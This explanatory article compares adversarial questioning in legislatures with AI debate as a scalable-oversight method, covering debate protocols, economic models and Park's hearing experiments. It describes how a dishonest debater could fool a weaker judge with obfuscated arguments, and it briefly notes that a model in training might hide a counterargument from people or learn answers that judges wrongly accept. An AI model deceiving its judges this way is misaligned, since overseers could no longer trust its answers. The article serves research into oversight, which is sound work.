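# What adversarial questioning in legislatures shows about AI debate as an oversight method

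## What are legislative scrutiny and AI debate, and how do their parts correspond?

In legislative scrutiny, members of a legislature question ministers, officials and other witnesses, in the chamber or in committee, to find out what a government has done and hold it to account. Much of this questioning is adversarial, because the person asking often belongs to a rival party and gains if the answer goes badly. AI debate sets up a similar conflict of interest between two AI systems. They argue against each other over a question, and a judge weaker than either of them decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method.

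Scalable oversight is the problem of how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Legislators face a similar, older problem. A member of parliament cannot redo a ministry's cost estimates or read all the advice its officials wrote, but still has to judge the minister's account of them. Irving and colleagues compared AI debate to legal argument, where experts explain technical matters to judges and jurors who have no training in them. They thought that knowing when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. Legislatures offer a similar comparison, with a long public record of what each side said.

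### Forms of legislative scrutiny

Question time is a scheduled session in which members question ministers in the chamber. In the UK House of Commons it takes up an hour on most sitting days, and each department answers once every five sitting weeks, according to the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024). An MP asks a question submitted in advance and the minister replies. The MP may then ask one follow-up, called a supplementary, and the Speaker, who chairs the House, can call other MPs to ask more on the same subject. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Questions* explains that civil servants draft the minister's first answer and a full background briefing for the supplementaries.

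Prime Minister's Questions runs for half an hour every sitting Wednesday. A ballot picks 15 MPs to ask questions. Most submit the same question about the prime minister's engagements, because it lets them follow up on any subject. This practice became routine in the mid-1970s. The Leader of the Opposition gets six questions and the leader of the third-largest party gets two, and neither has to give notice. According to UK Parliament's *Prime Minister's Questions and the role of the Speaker*, the Speaker keeps order but ministers are responsible for their own remarks, and nobody in the chamber rules on whether an answer was true.

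The questioner is not always an opponent. *Questions to the Prime Minister* (Bates, Kerr and colleagues, 2014) compared the opening sessions of five prime ministers, from Margaret Thatcher to David Cameron, and sorted the questions into standard, unanswerable and "helpful" ones.

Written questions are slower and attract less attention. Departments should answer within five working days, and they may decline if finding the information would cost more than £850. The MP who asked the question judges the reply. The Ministerial Code, the rulebook for UK ministers, requires both spoken and written answers to be accurate and truthful. Ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to offer their resignation to the prime minister, so the head of the government under scrutiny also enforces the rule.

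Committee hearings allow longer questioning of a wider range of people. In the Commons, select committees of MPs from several parties question ministers, officials and outsiders, then agree a report. They can compel most people in the UK to attend, but the Institute for Government notes that this power does not cover ministers or members of either House, so a committee can only invite the prime minister. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a Commons committee that drafted proposals for enforcing the power chose to keep that exemption and did not seek a power to make witnesses answer questions once they attended.

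The US Congress has no question time, so most public questioning happens in hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes how they run. The chair opens by defining the subject, witnesses often testify under oath, and members may take turns questioning them for fixed lengths of time. A witness has no right to present evidence or cross-examine other witnesses, though a committee can allow it.

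In an investigation, a committee can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In most House committees the chair can do this alone. Anyone who refuses risks prosecution for contempt or a civil suit. Many committees can take depositions, which are sworn private interviews. House rules let a committee's lawyers conduct these with no member present, and give the majority and the minority equal time. The Congressional Research Service suggests that witnesses may answer more candidly in private than at a public hearing. After the investigation, the committee and the chamber can choose to publish findings, draft a law or do nothing.

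### The debate protocol

The simplest version that Irving and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater gains what the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

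The judge works from an instruction in ordinary language, for instance to pick the debater that said the most useful true thing.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows one line of objections to a point simple enough for the judge to settle, without listing every fact about both places. A debater that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because the switch concedes that it could not defend Alaska against Bali.

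AI debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is the winning strategy, and a system trained to win will learn it. Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from the theory of computation, but they leave it to experiments to show whether it holds in any given setting.

In their own small experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit and gave different labels for it, one true and one false. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a simple image classifier that could not otherwise see the picture. The programs could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and chose the honest program's label on 88.9% of images when the debaters picked the six.

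In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage over the courtroom, since no one has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters usually assign opposite answers instead, so that one side is always wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one system proposes an answer and another criticises it. This arrangement is closer to question time, in which one person has a record to defend and the other mostly attacks.

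### Training a system and checking an answer

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train AI systems. Over many rounds, the judge's verdicts serve as the reward, and the systems are supposed to become honest because honest arguments win. After training, a system can give its answer without a debate. People do not have time to judge every training round, so a model that predicts their verdicts can judge most of them.

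Debate can also be used to check a single answer from a finished model before someone relies on it. Many experiments resemble this use because it takes far less work than training. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran finished language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) through debates on nine sets of questions, and they stated that this gave no direct evidence about training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did include training. Its models practised against copies of themselves, and judges became more accurate as a result. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose doing both, first training a system by debate and then continuing to debate and retrain on its outputs while it is in use.

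Question time plausibly has both effects too. It tests individual answers on Wednesdays, and the prospect of being questioned may change what a government does during the rest of the week. Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP for over forty years, believed that once MPs could ask the prime minister about anything, prime ministers began looking into their colleagues' departments much more closely. Bates and colleagues cite Dalyell's view but do not test it.

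### Consultancy, the version without an opponent

To find out whether an opponent adds anything, researchers need to compare debate with a setup that has no opponent. In one such setup, called consultancy, a single AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question it.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the comparison between debate and consultancy in an experiment with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read, seeing only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and they got double the word allowance so that judges read as much per round as in a debate. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference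 disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy to represent a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to earn high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound right. But Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant is wrong half the time. They would be more impressed if judges did clearly better with debate than when answering alone.

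Consultancy also describes how most people now use AI. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, they ask one model, read its case for an answer, perhaps challenge it a little, and decide whether to accept the answer.

### Matching the parts

| AI debate | Question time | Committee hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | An MP's question, with or without notice | The subject the chair defines |
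| Debater with an answer to defend | Minister | Witness |
| Opposing debater | Opposition member | Hostile committee member, sometimes a rival witness |
| Alternating statements | Answer and supplementary | Timed rounds of questions |
| Judge | Other MPs, the press, voters | The committee, the full chamber, voters |
| Reward | Votes and standing in the party | Votes for the members; reputation, budget or legal safety for the witness |

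The questioner is the hardest part to match to a role in debate. A committee that questions one witness and then writes its own conclusions acts as both opponent and judge. This is the set-up of consultancy, in which a judge questions a single expert. The hearing becomes more like a debate when someone in the room knows enough to contradict the witness and stands to gain by doing so. When the minister's own side asks a "helpful" question, nobody acts as the opponent.

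The rewards in legislatures and AI debate correspond only loosely. Two parties competing for the same seats play a nearly zero-sum game, but a debater is rewarded for one exchange, while voters reward a politician for years of conduct on every subject. Officials and outside witnesses do not stand for election.

An exchange at Prime Minister's Questions on 1 December 2021 (recorded in Hansard, the official record) shows how the parts correspond. Keir Starmer, then Leader of the Opposition, asked Boris Johnson whether a Christmas party for dozens of people had taken place in Downing Street on 18 December 2020, when Covid rules restricted gatherings. Johnson replied that No. 10 had followed all the guidance completely, and joked about Labour's own Christmas party. Starmer then cited the guidance in force on that date, which ruled out work Christmas parties.

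Here Johnson is the debater defending an answer and Starmer is his opponent. The question contained a specific claim, that a party took place on a certain day. Johnson talked about compliance instead and left open whether there had been a party. Starmer then did roughly what an opponent is supposed to do under the protocol, attacking the weak point with a claim that listeners could look up without trusting him. The judge in an AI debate would now have to name a winner, whereas the Commons session moved on to other things and ended without a ruling. Viewers could hold the reply against Johnson, but their only formal means of doing so was a general election that might be years away.

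### Three differences

In a legislature, the witness usually knows more than the questioner. Johnson could ask the building's staff what had happened there, but Starmer could not. AI debate, by contrast, relies on the two sides being about equally strong, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues get this balance by using the same model for both sides, and Michael and colleagues by giving both debaters the full story, which the judge doesn't have. Speaking time in a legislature is also unequal. Bates and colleagues found that in Cameron's first ten sessions, the prime minister produced 60% of the words and the Leader of the Opposition 11.5%.

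A legislature often reaches no verdict. Question time produces none, and the half-hour debate that closes each day in the Commons ends without a vote, as do debates in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Most debates in the House of Lords take place on a motion to "take note" of a subject, which lets the House discuss it without deciding anything, as the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons explains.

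Legislators also don't often learn what the true answer was. They did in the Downing Street case, but only after a police investigation led to fines over a gathering on that date and an inquiry by the Commons Privileges Committee found, in June 2023, that Johnson had deliberately misled the House. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them* recounts an earlier case in which two witnesses were found to have deliberately misled a select committee, and the House agreed in October 2016 to admonish them. Michael and colleagues, by contrast, showed everyone in their experiment the correct answer as soon as the judge had decided, so judges could learn from their mistakes. They add that a working AI debate system would not necessarily be able to provide this feedback.

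## When should opposed advocates bring out the truth, in theory?

A judge who is never told the true answer can't learn from experience whom to trust, so has to rely on the speakers' incentives. Economists have modelled those incentives since the 1980s, mostly asking what informed people will choose to reveal. Computer scientists who work on AI debate ask how much a judge with little time can check. The two groups use different mathematics but need similar assumptions.

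### Speakers who can hide facts but not invent them

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied speakers who can withhold information but can't lie, for instance because they must document every claim. They found that a sufficiently sceptical judge may not need an opposing advocate to learn the truth.

Suppose a minister knows how many of ten targets a programme met, and wants the judge to believe the number is high. A minister whose programme met all ten will publish the figure, so a judge who hears nothing can rule out ten. A minister whose programme met nine now gains by publishing too, because silence would suggest nine or fewer. The same reasoning applies to eight, then seven, and so on. Only a minister whose programme met none has no reason to speak, so the judge can read silence as zero.

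This judge has to know what the minister wants, what the minister knows and which facts matter. If the judge knows less, competition between speakers can make up for it. When their interests are sufficiently opposed, at least one speaker will prefer the right decision whenever the judge is about to make a wrong one, and will be able to prove the case for it. Even a judge who takes every statement at face value will then decide correctly. The argument fails when both sides gain from the same mistake, as when two parties would both rather not discuss the cost of a popular policy.

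The weakest assumption is that everyone knows the speaker has the information. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) describes a later model by Shin (1994) in which each party receives evidence only some of the time. A party that stays silent may then have no evidence, and each party reports only the evidence that helps its case. The cost limit on written questions gives UK departments a similar excuse, since a refusal could mean that the figure is embarrassing or just that it is expensive to find.

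### Why advocates may search harder

Someone also has to look for the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked whether one neutral investigator or two partisan ones would search better when their pay can depend only on the final decision.

In a simplified example, a government may close a hospital, expand it or leave it alone. Anyone who looks for evidence in favour of closing has a 40% chance of finding some, and the same goes for expanding. If only one kind of evidence turns up, the government acts on it. If both kinds or neither turn up, it leaves the hospital alone.

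Suppose a neutral investigator earns a bonus whenever the government acts. Searching on one side earns the bonus 40% of the time, and searching on both sides earns it 48% of the time. The second search adds only eight percentage points because its findings may cancel out those of the first. Now suppose two advocates each earn a bonus only when their own side prevails. If both search, each wins 24% of the time, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins. Searching therefore raises an advocate's chance of a bonus by 24 points, while the second search raises the investigator's by only eight, so the investigator would need a bonus three times as large as an advocate's to search on both sides.

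The theoretical case for opposed advocates depends on tying their pay to the decision. An employer who could pay for the evidence itself, even when evidence for one side cancels out evidence for the other, would have less need for advocates. AI debate fits this assumption well because the debaters' reward depends on the verdict. Legislatures fit the theory less well because a minister has a whole department to search for evidence and an opposition MP has only a few staff, which makes the search harder for the MP.

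### Speech that nobody can check

Opposed speakers can convey much less when they can't prove their claims. In *Information Transmission in Debate*, Austen-Smith (1990) treated legislative speeches as cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that speakers lose nothing by making and listeners can't verify.

A minister who knows whether a bill will work, but wants it to pass either way, will always say that it works, so other members learn nothing from the speech. If the minister would rather withdraw a bill that doesn't work, they can learn from the same speech. Cheap talk can inform listeners only to the extent that they and the speaker would want similar things if they knew the same facts. Members of rival parties often wouldn't, so in theory their speeches should rarely change each other's minds.

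The pure case probably understates how much speech can reveal, because real legislators have reputations and some of their claims can be checked later. Glazer and Rubinstein cite a model by Lipman and Seppi (1995) in which debaters can make unproven claims and opponents can bring evidence against them. In this model, a small amount of provable information can be enough for the judge to reasonably believe a speaker whom nobody has refuted.

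### Rules for a judge who can hear only two arguments

Judges usually can't hear every argument. Glazer and Rubinstein asked which debate rules produce the fewest wrong verdicts when there is time for only two arguments.

In their example, a decision depends on five aspects of a case. Each favours debater 1 or debater 2, and the side with at least three should win. Both debaters know which of the 32 possible combinations is true, and the judge starts with no information about it. Debaters can only point to aspects that really favour them. The judge fixes in advance which arguments will win.

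Suppose only debater 1 speaks and presents two favourable aspects. If any two are enough to win, the judge makes a mistake in all ten combinations where debater 1 has exactly two. The judge does better by asking for two aspects from the same group, where one group contains aspects 1, 2 and 3 and the other contains 4 and 5. A debater with three favourable aspects always has such a pair, while a debater with only two has one in just four of the ten combinations, so the mistakes fall from ten to four.

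| Who speaks | What debater 1 needs to win | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Debater 1, with two arguments | Any two aspects | 10 |
| Debater 1, with two arguments | Two neighbouring aspects, such as 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Debater 1, with two arguments | Two from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both at once, with one argument each | Best possible rule | 5 |
| Debater 1, then debater 2, with one argument each | Best possible rule | 3 |

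Adding an opponent doesn't automatically help. Two debaters who speak at the same time do worse than one speaker under a good rule. The best result comes from letting debater 2 reply, with a fixed list of replies that count:

- Aspect 2 answers aspect 1.
- Aspect 3 or 5 answers aspect 2.
- Aspect 4 answers aspect 3.
- Aspect 2 or 5 answers aspect 4.
- Aspect 1 or 4 answers aspect 5.

If aspects 1, 2 and 4 favour debater 1, opening with aspect 1 wins, because debater 2 can't reply with aspect 2. If only aspects 1 and 4 favour debater 1, debater 2 can answer either opening with aspect 2 and rightly wins. The wrong debater still wins in three cases. Debater 1 wins with only aspects 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, and loses with 1, 3 and 5.

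The reply has to match the opening argument, even though all five aspects carry equal weight. Aspects 1 and 3, for example, don't answer each other. If an advocate doesn't give the right reply, the judge treats that as an admission about the aspect it would have cited.

People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education was improving in most capital cities, after an opponent had shown that it got worse in Bangkok. They could reply with proof of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of a different group of 62 students chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that replying to Bangkok with a distant city sounds like admitting that education got worse in Manila too, though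 they describe the evidence as preliminary.

The model's judge can commit to a complicated rule and make both debaters understand it, which voters can hardly do. If a rule can only distinguish cities in the Far East from all others, the best debate with a reply leads to seven mistakes, more than the best rule for a single speaker.

All the counts in the table are for debates in which debaters must prove everything they say. Glazer and Rubinstein mention another debate that drops this requirement and makes no mistakes. Debater 1 lists three aspects without proving any of them, and debater 2 wins by showing that one of the three is false, so the judge has to check only one fact. AI debate works in much the same way, and both require the opponent to know which claim is false.

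### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues applied the idea to far larger problems. Their judge works in polynomial time, so the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This is a rough standard for what a computer can do in practice. Working alone, the judge can answer the questions in a class called P. Given a proposed solution, it can also handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as large sudoku puzzles. Adding an opponent who can attack the solution extends the range again, and so does each further round.

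If the number of rounds can grow with the question, optimal play lets the judge decide any question in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly only after an astronomical amount of time. The proof uses the known fact that every problem in PSPACE is equivalent to asking whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length. The debaters play that game, and the judge only has to recognise who won at the end.

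Counting prime numbers is one of their examples. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 26. She has to say how many lie below 50 and how many above, and the two numbers must add up to her total. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers must be false. Her opponent, Bob, picks a false one, and she has to split that range the same way. After about seven splits they reach a single number, say 91, which Alice calls prime. The judge checks that 91 is 7 times 13, and Alice loses. For a billion numbers, the debate would need about thirty splits.

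Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. In their method, Alice writes down every step of a calculation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result at that step and the two values that went into it. For a calculation with about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits (zeros or ones). They proved that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

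These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob must know at each split which half contains the false count, and for large numbers, working that out may be as hard as the original problem. Irving and colleagues didn't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems in this way before human judges. They found workable remedies for some dishonest tactics. To stop evasive answers, for example, they made debaters state explicit claims and argue over one claim at a time. But they found no remedy for the obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate.

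One example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that tests show is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which to attack without factoring the number. If the debate moves to either claim, the dishonest debater splits that range again. Any claim the judge examines will almost certainly be true.

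Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, since an honest debater could explain that factoring is unusually hard. They worried more about the physics debates, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. A debater can build a dishonest argument by repeatedly choosing a subclaim that sounds reasonable, would help the case, and has about an even chance of being true if the case is false. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

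The honest side can't just demand that opponents find an error or concede. Honest arguments may also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest critic can say that one of those steps must be wrong. Whether or not the argument is honest, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls sound and the other calls flawed without being able to find the flaw. A legislature could face this problem with a spending forecast built on two hundred assumptions. An opposition economist may be confident that the total is wrong without knowing which assumption to question.

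Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited power, a judge can trust only conclusions that those debaters could have verified themselves. They added that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't write out an argument for it that a layperson could check. An AI system may also know many things this way.

### Three protocols for debaters with limited power

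*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having one debater write out the whole argument. The opponent then points to a single faulty step, and the judge examines only that step. An honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument becomes.

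One example in the debate literature is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One AI system goes through the studies and excludes those with clear flaws. For each study, it also estimates how likely a human rater is to agree that the flaw exists. If it estimates 75% for one study and its opponent objects, the question goes to human raters. The first system wins if roughly three-quarters of them agree that the flaw exists. More human judgements are needed if small errors in these estimates can add up to a large change in the final answer.

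The main limitation is that somebody has to produce the full argument in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an argument in that form can be too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning was short. Debaters can then explore only part of the argument, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and states whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error, provided she gets the direction right.

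Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. If she hides the error again among ten further subclaims, the gain shrinks to about one point. The general proof shows that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't reliably tell from the truth, using computation comparable to hers. The computation required rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small.

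This protection also makes it harder for honest provers to win, because Bob can express doubt about every step of a correct argument too. They need a stable argument, meaning one in which small errors in the subclaims can't cause a large error in the conclusion. The paper measures stability with a number called ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. A proof with a hundred necessary steps has a ρ of 100, so tiny doubts about each step could overturn it completely. When Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Buhl and colleagues regard this as a loss of usefulness more than of safety, because the protocol gives no answer instead of a false one.

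The original version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. A July 2026 revision corrects the error, and the three researchers who found it are now co-authors. The corrected guarantee still holds only on average over many questions, and the strategy that defeats a dishonest Alice may depend on how that particular Alice argues.

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen removed both limitations in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In their protocol, Alice again divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

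Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one of the papers she cited at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a misdescribed one. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false one would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. He can object that this argument is too sensitive to a single error.

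The probabilities multiply when the argument has several levels. With a one in four chance at each of three levels, a single debate catches a false claim at least one time in 64. About 300 repetitions would catch it more than 99% of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the entire argument would require looking at 970,299 statements.

Bob only needs to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on the papers; he doesn't need to know which ones are bad. Honesty is now the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this general kind can do substantially better if it treats the human judge as a black box that it can only question. Alice still has to find a stable argument and know the answers to its subclaims, so the protocol doesn't work for knowledge that an AI system can't break down in this way.

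### Whether the judge needs an opponent

If random checks can catch a liar, a judge might not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, argue that debate relies on doubtful assumptions, including that the two AI systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. They designed protocols in which a judge questions a single system.

Their main condition, which resembles stability, is that the result of a calculation must stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements in it are wrong. The judge can then spot-check a few of the judgements, and the system proves mathematically that it processed the rest correctly. The number of checks depends mainly on the size of that fraction. A task designer can make the task more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

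Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this can't work for every calculation. If the outcome depends on every judgement being right, a judge with one source has to check them all. An opponent who knows where the error is can save that work. In economics, Milgrom and Roberts similarly concluded that a capable, well-informed judge may learn everything from one interested party, while a weaker judge needs competing parties. An opponent seems to matter most when one error can change the outcome and the judge is weak, provided the opponent can find the error.

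### The conditions that both literatures share

The debate has to reach a claim that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The economic models build in a similar condition by assuming that advocates can't lie. In Austen-Smith's model, where anyone can say anything, debate conveys little information. Checking also has to give the right answer. Buhl and colleagues list reliable human judgement as a separate assumption, because debaters trained on a judge's verdicts will learn to give answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

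At least one speaker must gain by correcting an error. A zero-sum reward is supposed to guarantee this in AI debate, but Buhl and colleagues describe how it could fail. During training, a system might avoid trying a good counterargument in order to keep it hidden from people, and then never learn to use it. In a legislature, two parties with a shared interest in keeping quiet can simply leave the error uncorrected.

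The opponent must also be able to expose the error. In the early results, Bob had to know exactly where it was, but under the protocol of October 2026 he only has to choose sensible places to look. This is encouraging for legislatures, where the questioner usually knows less than the witness. An MP who can't audit a claim that two-thirds of a hundred building projects are on schedule can still ask for the records of a few chosen at random. Random checks won't work for a claim that depends on one hidden assumption.

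Finally, the judge has to draw the right inference from silence. In doubly-efficient debate, people trust a finished system's output as long as its opponent points to no flaw, which is reasonable only if the opponent would have found and reported one. When a witness is silent, the judge should instead suspect that the missing answer is unfavourable. A sceptical judge of the kind Milgrom and Roberts describe would have correctly assumed from Boris Johnson's reply about the Downing Street party that the party had happened. But the same judge would have wrongly believed Johnson's assurance that No. 10 had followed all the guidance, because their model assumes that speakers can't lie.

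## When do legislators perform instead of seeking information?

Legislators can gain from a hearing without learning anything from it. In October 2021, a US House committee questioned Deanne Criswell, the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, about the response to Hurricane Ida. Ralph Norman, a Republican from South Carolina, used his questioning time to list crises at the border, in the economy and in Afghanistan, and complained that the administration had not dealt with them. *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023) gives this as an example of grandstanding, which means using speaking time to praise, attack or take positions for an audience instead of seeking information.

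Debate relies on someone benefiting from correcting errors, but a legislator who gains more from a good speech than from a correct answer may leave an error uncorrected. The political scientist Ju Yeon Park has studied when this happens, first with a mathematical model and a laboratory experiment, then with transcripts of almost 13,000 hearings.

### What a neutral witness is worth

*A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* (Park, 2017) describes a committee made up of a chair from the majority party and one member from the minority. They advise a decision-maker, such as the full chamber, who has to choose between two policies. One policy is right, and before any hearing each is equally likely to be the right one. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing. If there is one, the chair picks two witnesses and the minority member picks a third.

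Each witness is either neutral or an advocate. Neutral witnesses name the right policy 80% of the time. Advocates recommend the policy that the member who invited them prefers, whatever the facts. The decision-maker knows which witnesses are neutral, so she ignores the advocates and follows the neutral majority. If the neutral witnesses split evenly, or there are none, she tosses a coin.

| Neutral witnesses | How the decision-maker gets it right | Chance of being right |
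|---|---|---|
| 0 | The coin toss is right | 50% |
| 1 | The witness is right | 80% |
| 2 | Both are right (64%), or they disagree and the coin toss is right (16%) | 80% |
| 3 | All three are right (51.2%), or exactly two are (38.4%) | 89.6% |

The first neutral witness raises accuracy by 30 percentage points, the second doesn't raise it at all, and the third adds another 9.6 points. The second fails to help because the decision-maker has to guess at random whenever the two witnesses disagree. This is true only when both policies are equally likely to be right at the outset. The same arithmetic would apply to a panel of judges in an AI debate if they were equally reliable and made their mistakes independently, so two judges who settled ties at random would do no better than one.

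Opposition between speakers only helps if what they say depends on the facts. Advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model have to find real evidence to win, but Park's would say the same things whatever the facts were, so the decision-maker learns nothing from hearing one from each side.

### Why a member would invite an advocate

In the experiment, members who agree on the goal each earn 100 points when the decision-maker picks the right policy, so the first neutral witness is worth 30 points to each of them. But each neutral witness replaces an advocate, and every advocate earns the member who invited them a fixed payoff, which represents publicity and supporters' approval. A member can also earn this payoff by inviting an opponent and attacking them in public, as Park says Republicans did in 2013 when they questioned Hillary Clinton about the attack in Benghazi, Libya.

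Suppose each advocate earns 20 points. One of the members should still give up an advocate for a neutral witness, because the improvement is worth 30 points. Going from one neutral witness to three isn't worthwhile, because the chair would give up two advocates, worth 40 points, for an improvement worth only 9.6. A hearing with three neutral witnesses makes sense only if advocates earn less than 4.8 points each.

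Disagreement makes information less valuable to the members. When they disagree completely, a member earns the 100 points only if the decision-maker picks the right policy and the member prefers that policy. The right policy is the member's favourite only half the time, so the first neutral witness is now worth 15 points. Both members will invite only advocates if advocates still earn 20, but one neutral witness is still worth inviting if advocates earn 10.

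The last factor is whether the decision-maker has already taken a side. Suppose the decision-maker leans towards the majority's policy, but a single neutral witness supports the minority's, making it 80% likely that the minority's policy is right. The decision-maker will choose that policy unless they care more than four times as much about choosing correctly when the majority is right as when the minority is right. If the bias is weaker than this, the minority member has a strong reason to invite a neutral witness, because only credible evidence can change the decision. If the bias is stronger, one neutral witness can't change the decision, and both members grandstand.

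Park finds a real example of this in an account of the Senate Judiciary Committee in the mid-1980s, when Republicans controlled the committee and Joe Biden was its senior Democrat. Biden could only delay on issues that the majority would not negotiate. When a compromise was possible, he was often the one who looked for it, while the chairman waited.

### The experiment

Park tested the model on 135 students at New York University. They played in groups of three, as the chair, the minority member and the decision-maker, and the computer reshuffled the groups in each of 40 rounds. The decision-maker had to find a prize in one of two boxes instead of choosing a policy. Each committee member lost 20 points when a hearing was held. Park ran three sessions of each of five versions of the game.

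| Payoff per advocate | Do the members disagree? | Decision-maker | Hearings held | Neutral witnesses per hearing, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | No | Neutral | 94% | 2.99 |
| 20 points | No | Neutral | 97% | 1.15 |
| 20 points | Completely | Neutral | 98% | 0.40 |
| 10 points | Completely | Neutral | 73% | 0.70 |
| 10 points | Completely | Fully biased towards the chair's side | 25% | 0.17 |

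Rewarding members for inviting advocates had the clearest effect. Students who earned nothing for inviting advocates almost always filled the hearing with neutral witnesses. At 20 points per advocate, students invited about one, as the model predicts, even though they all still wanted the right answer.

Adding complete disagreement reduced the number from 1.15 to 0.40. This result is less certain because there were only three sessions per treatment, and the difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance when Park compares session averages. Cutting the payoff from 20 points to 10 while the members disagreed raised the number from 0.40 to 0.70, but this could easily be due to chance.

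When the decision-maker was fully biased, neutral witnesses fell from 0.70 to 0.17 per hearing, and the rate at which chairs held hearings fell from 73% to 25%. The drop in hearings probably overstates how much bias alone discourages them. In this treatment, the chair's two advocates earned exactly what the hearing cost, so the chair had nothing to gain or lose by holding one. The hearing rate also varied widely between sessions. Park suggests that some chairs may have skipped hearings to spare the minority member a loss.

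When the decision-maker was neutral, most invitations to neutral witnesses came from the chair. When the decision-maker was biased, no chair invited one, but minority members did in 24% of the hearings held. The model predicts no such invitations at this level of bias, and Park thinks these students may have hoped that the decision-maker would listen anyway.

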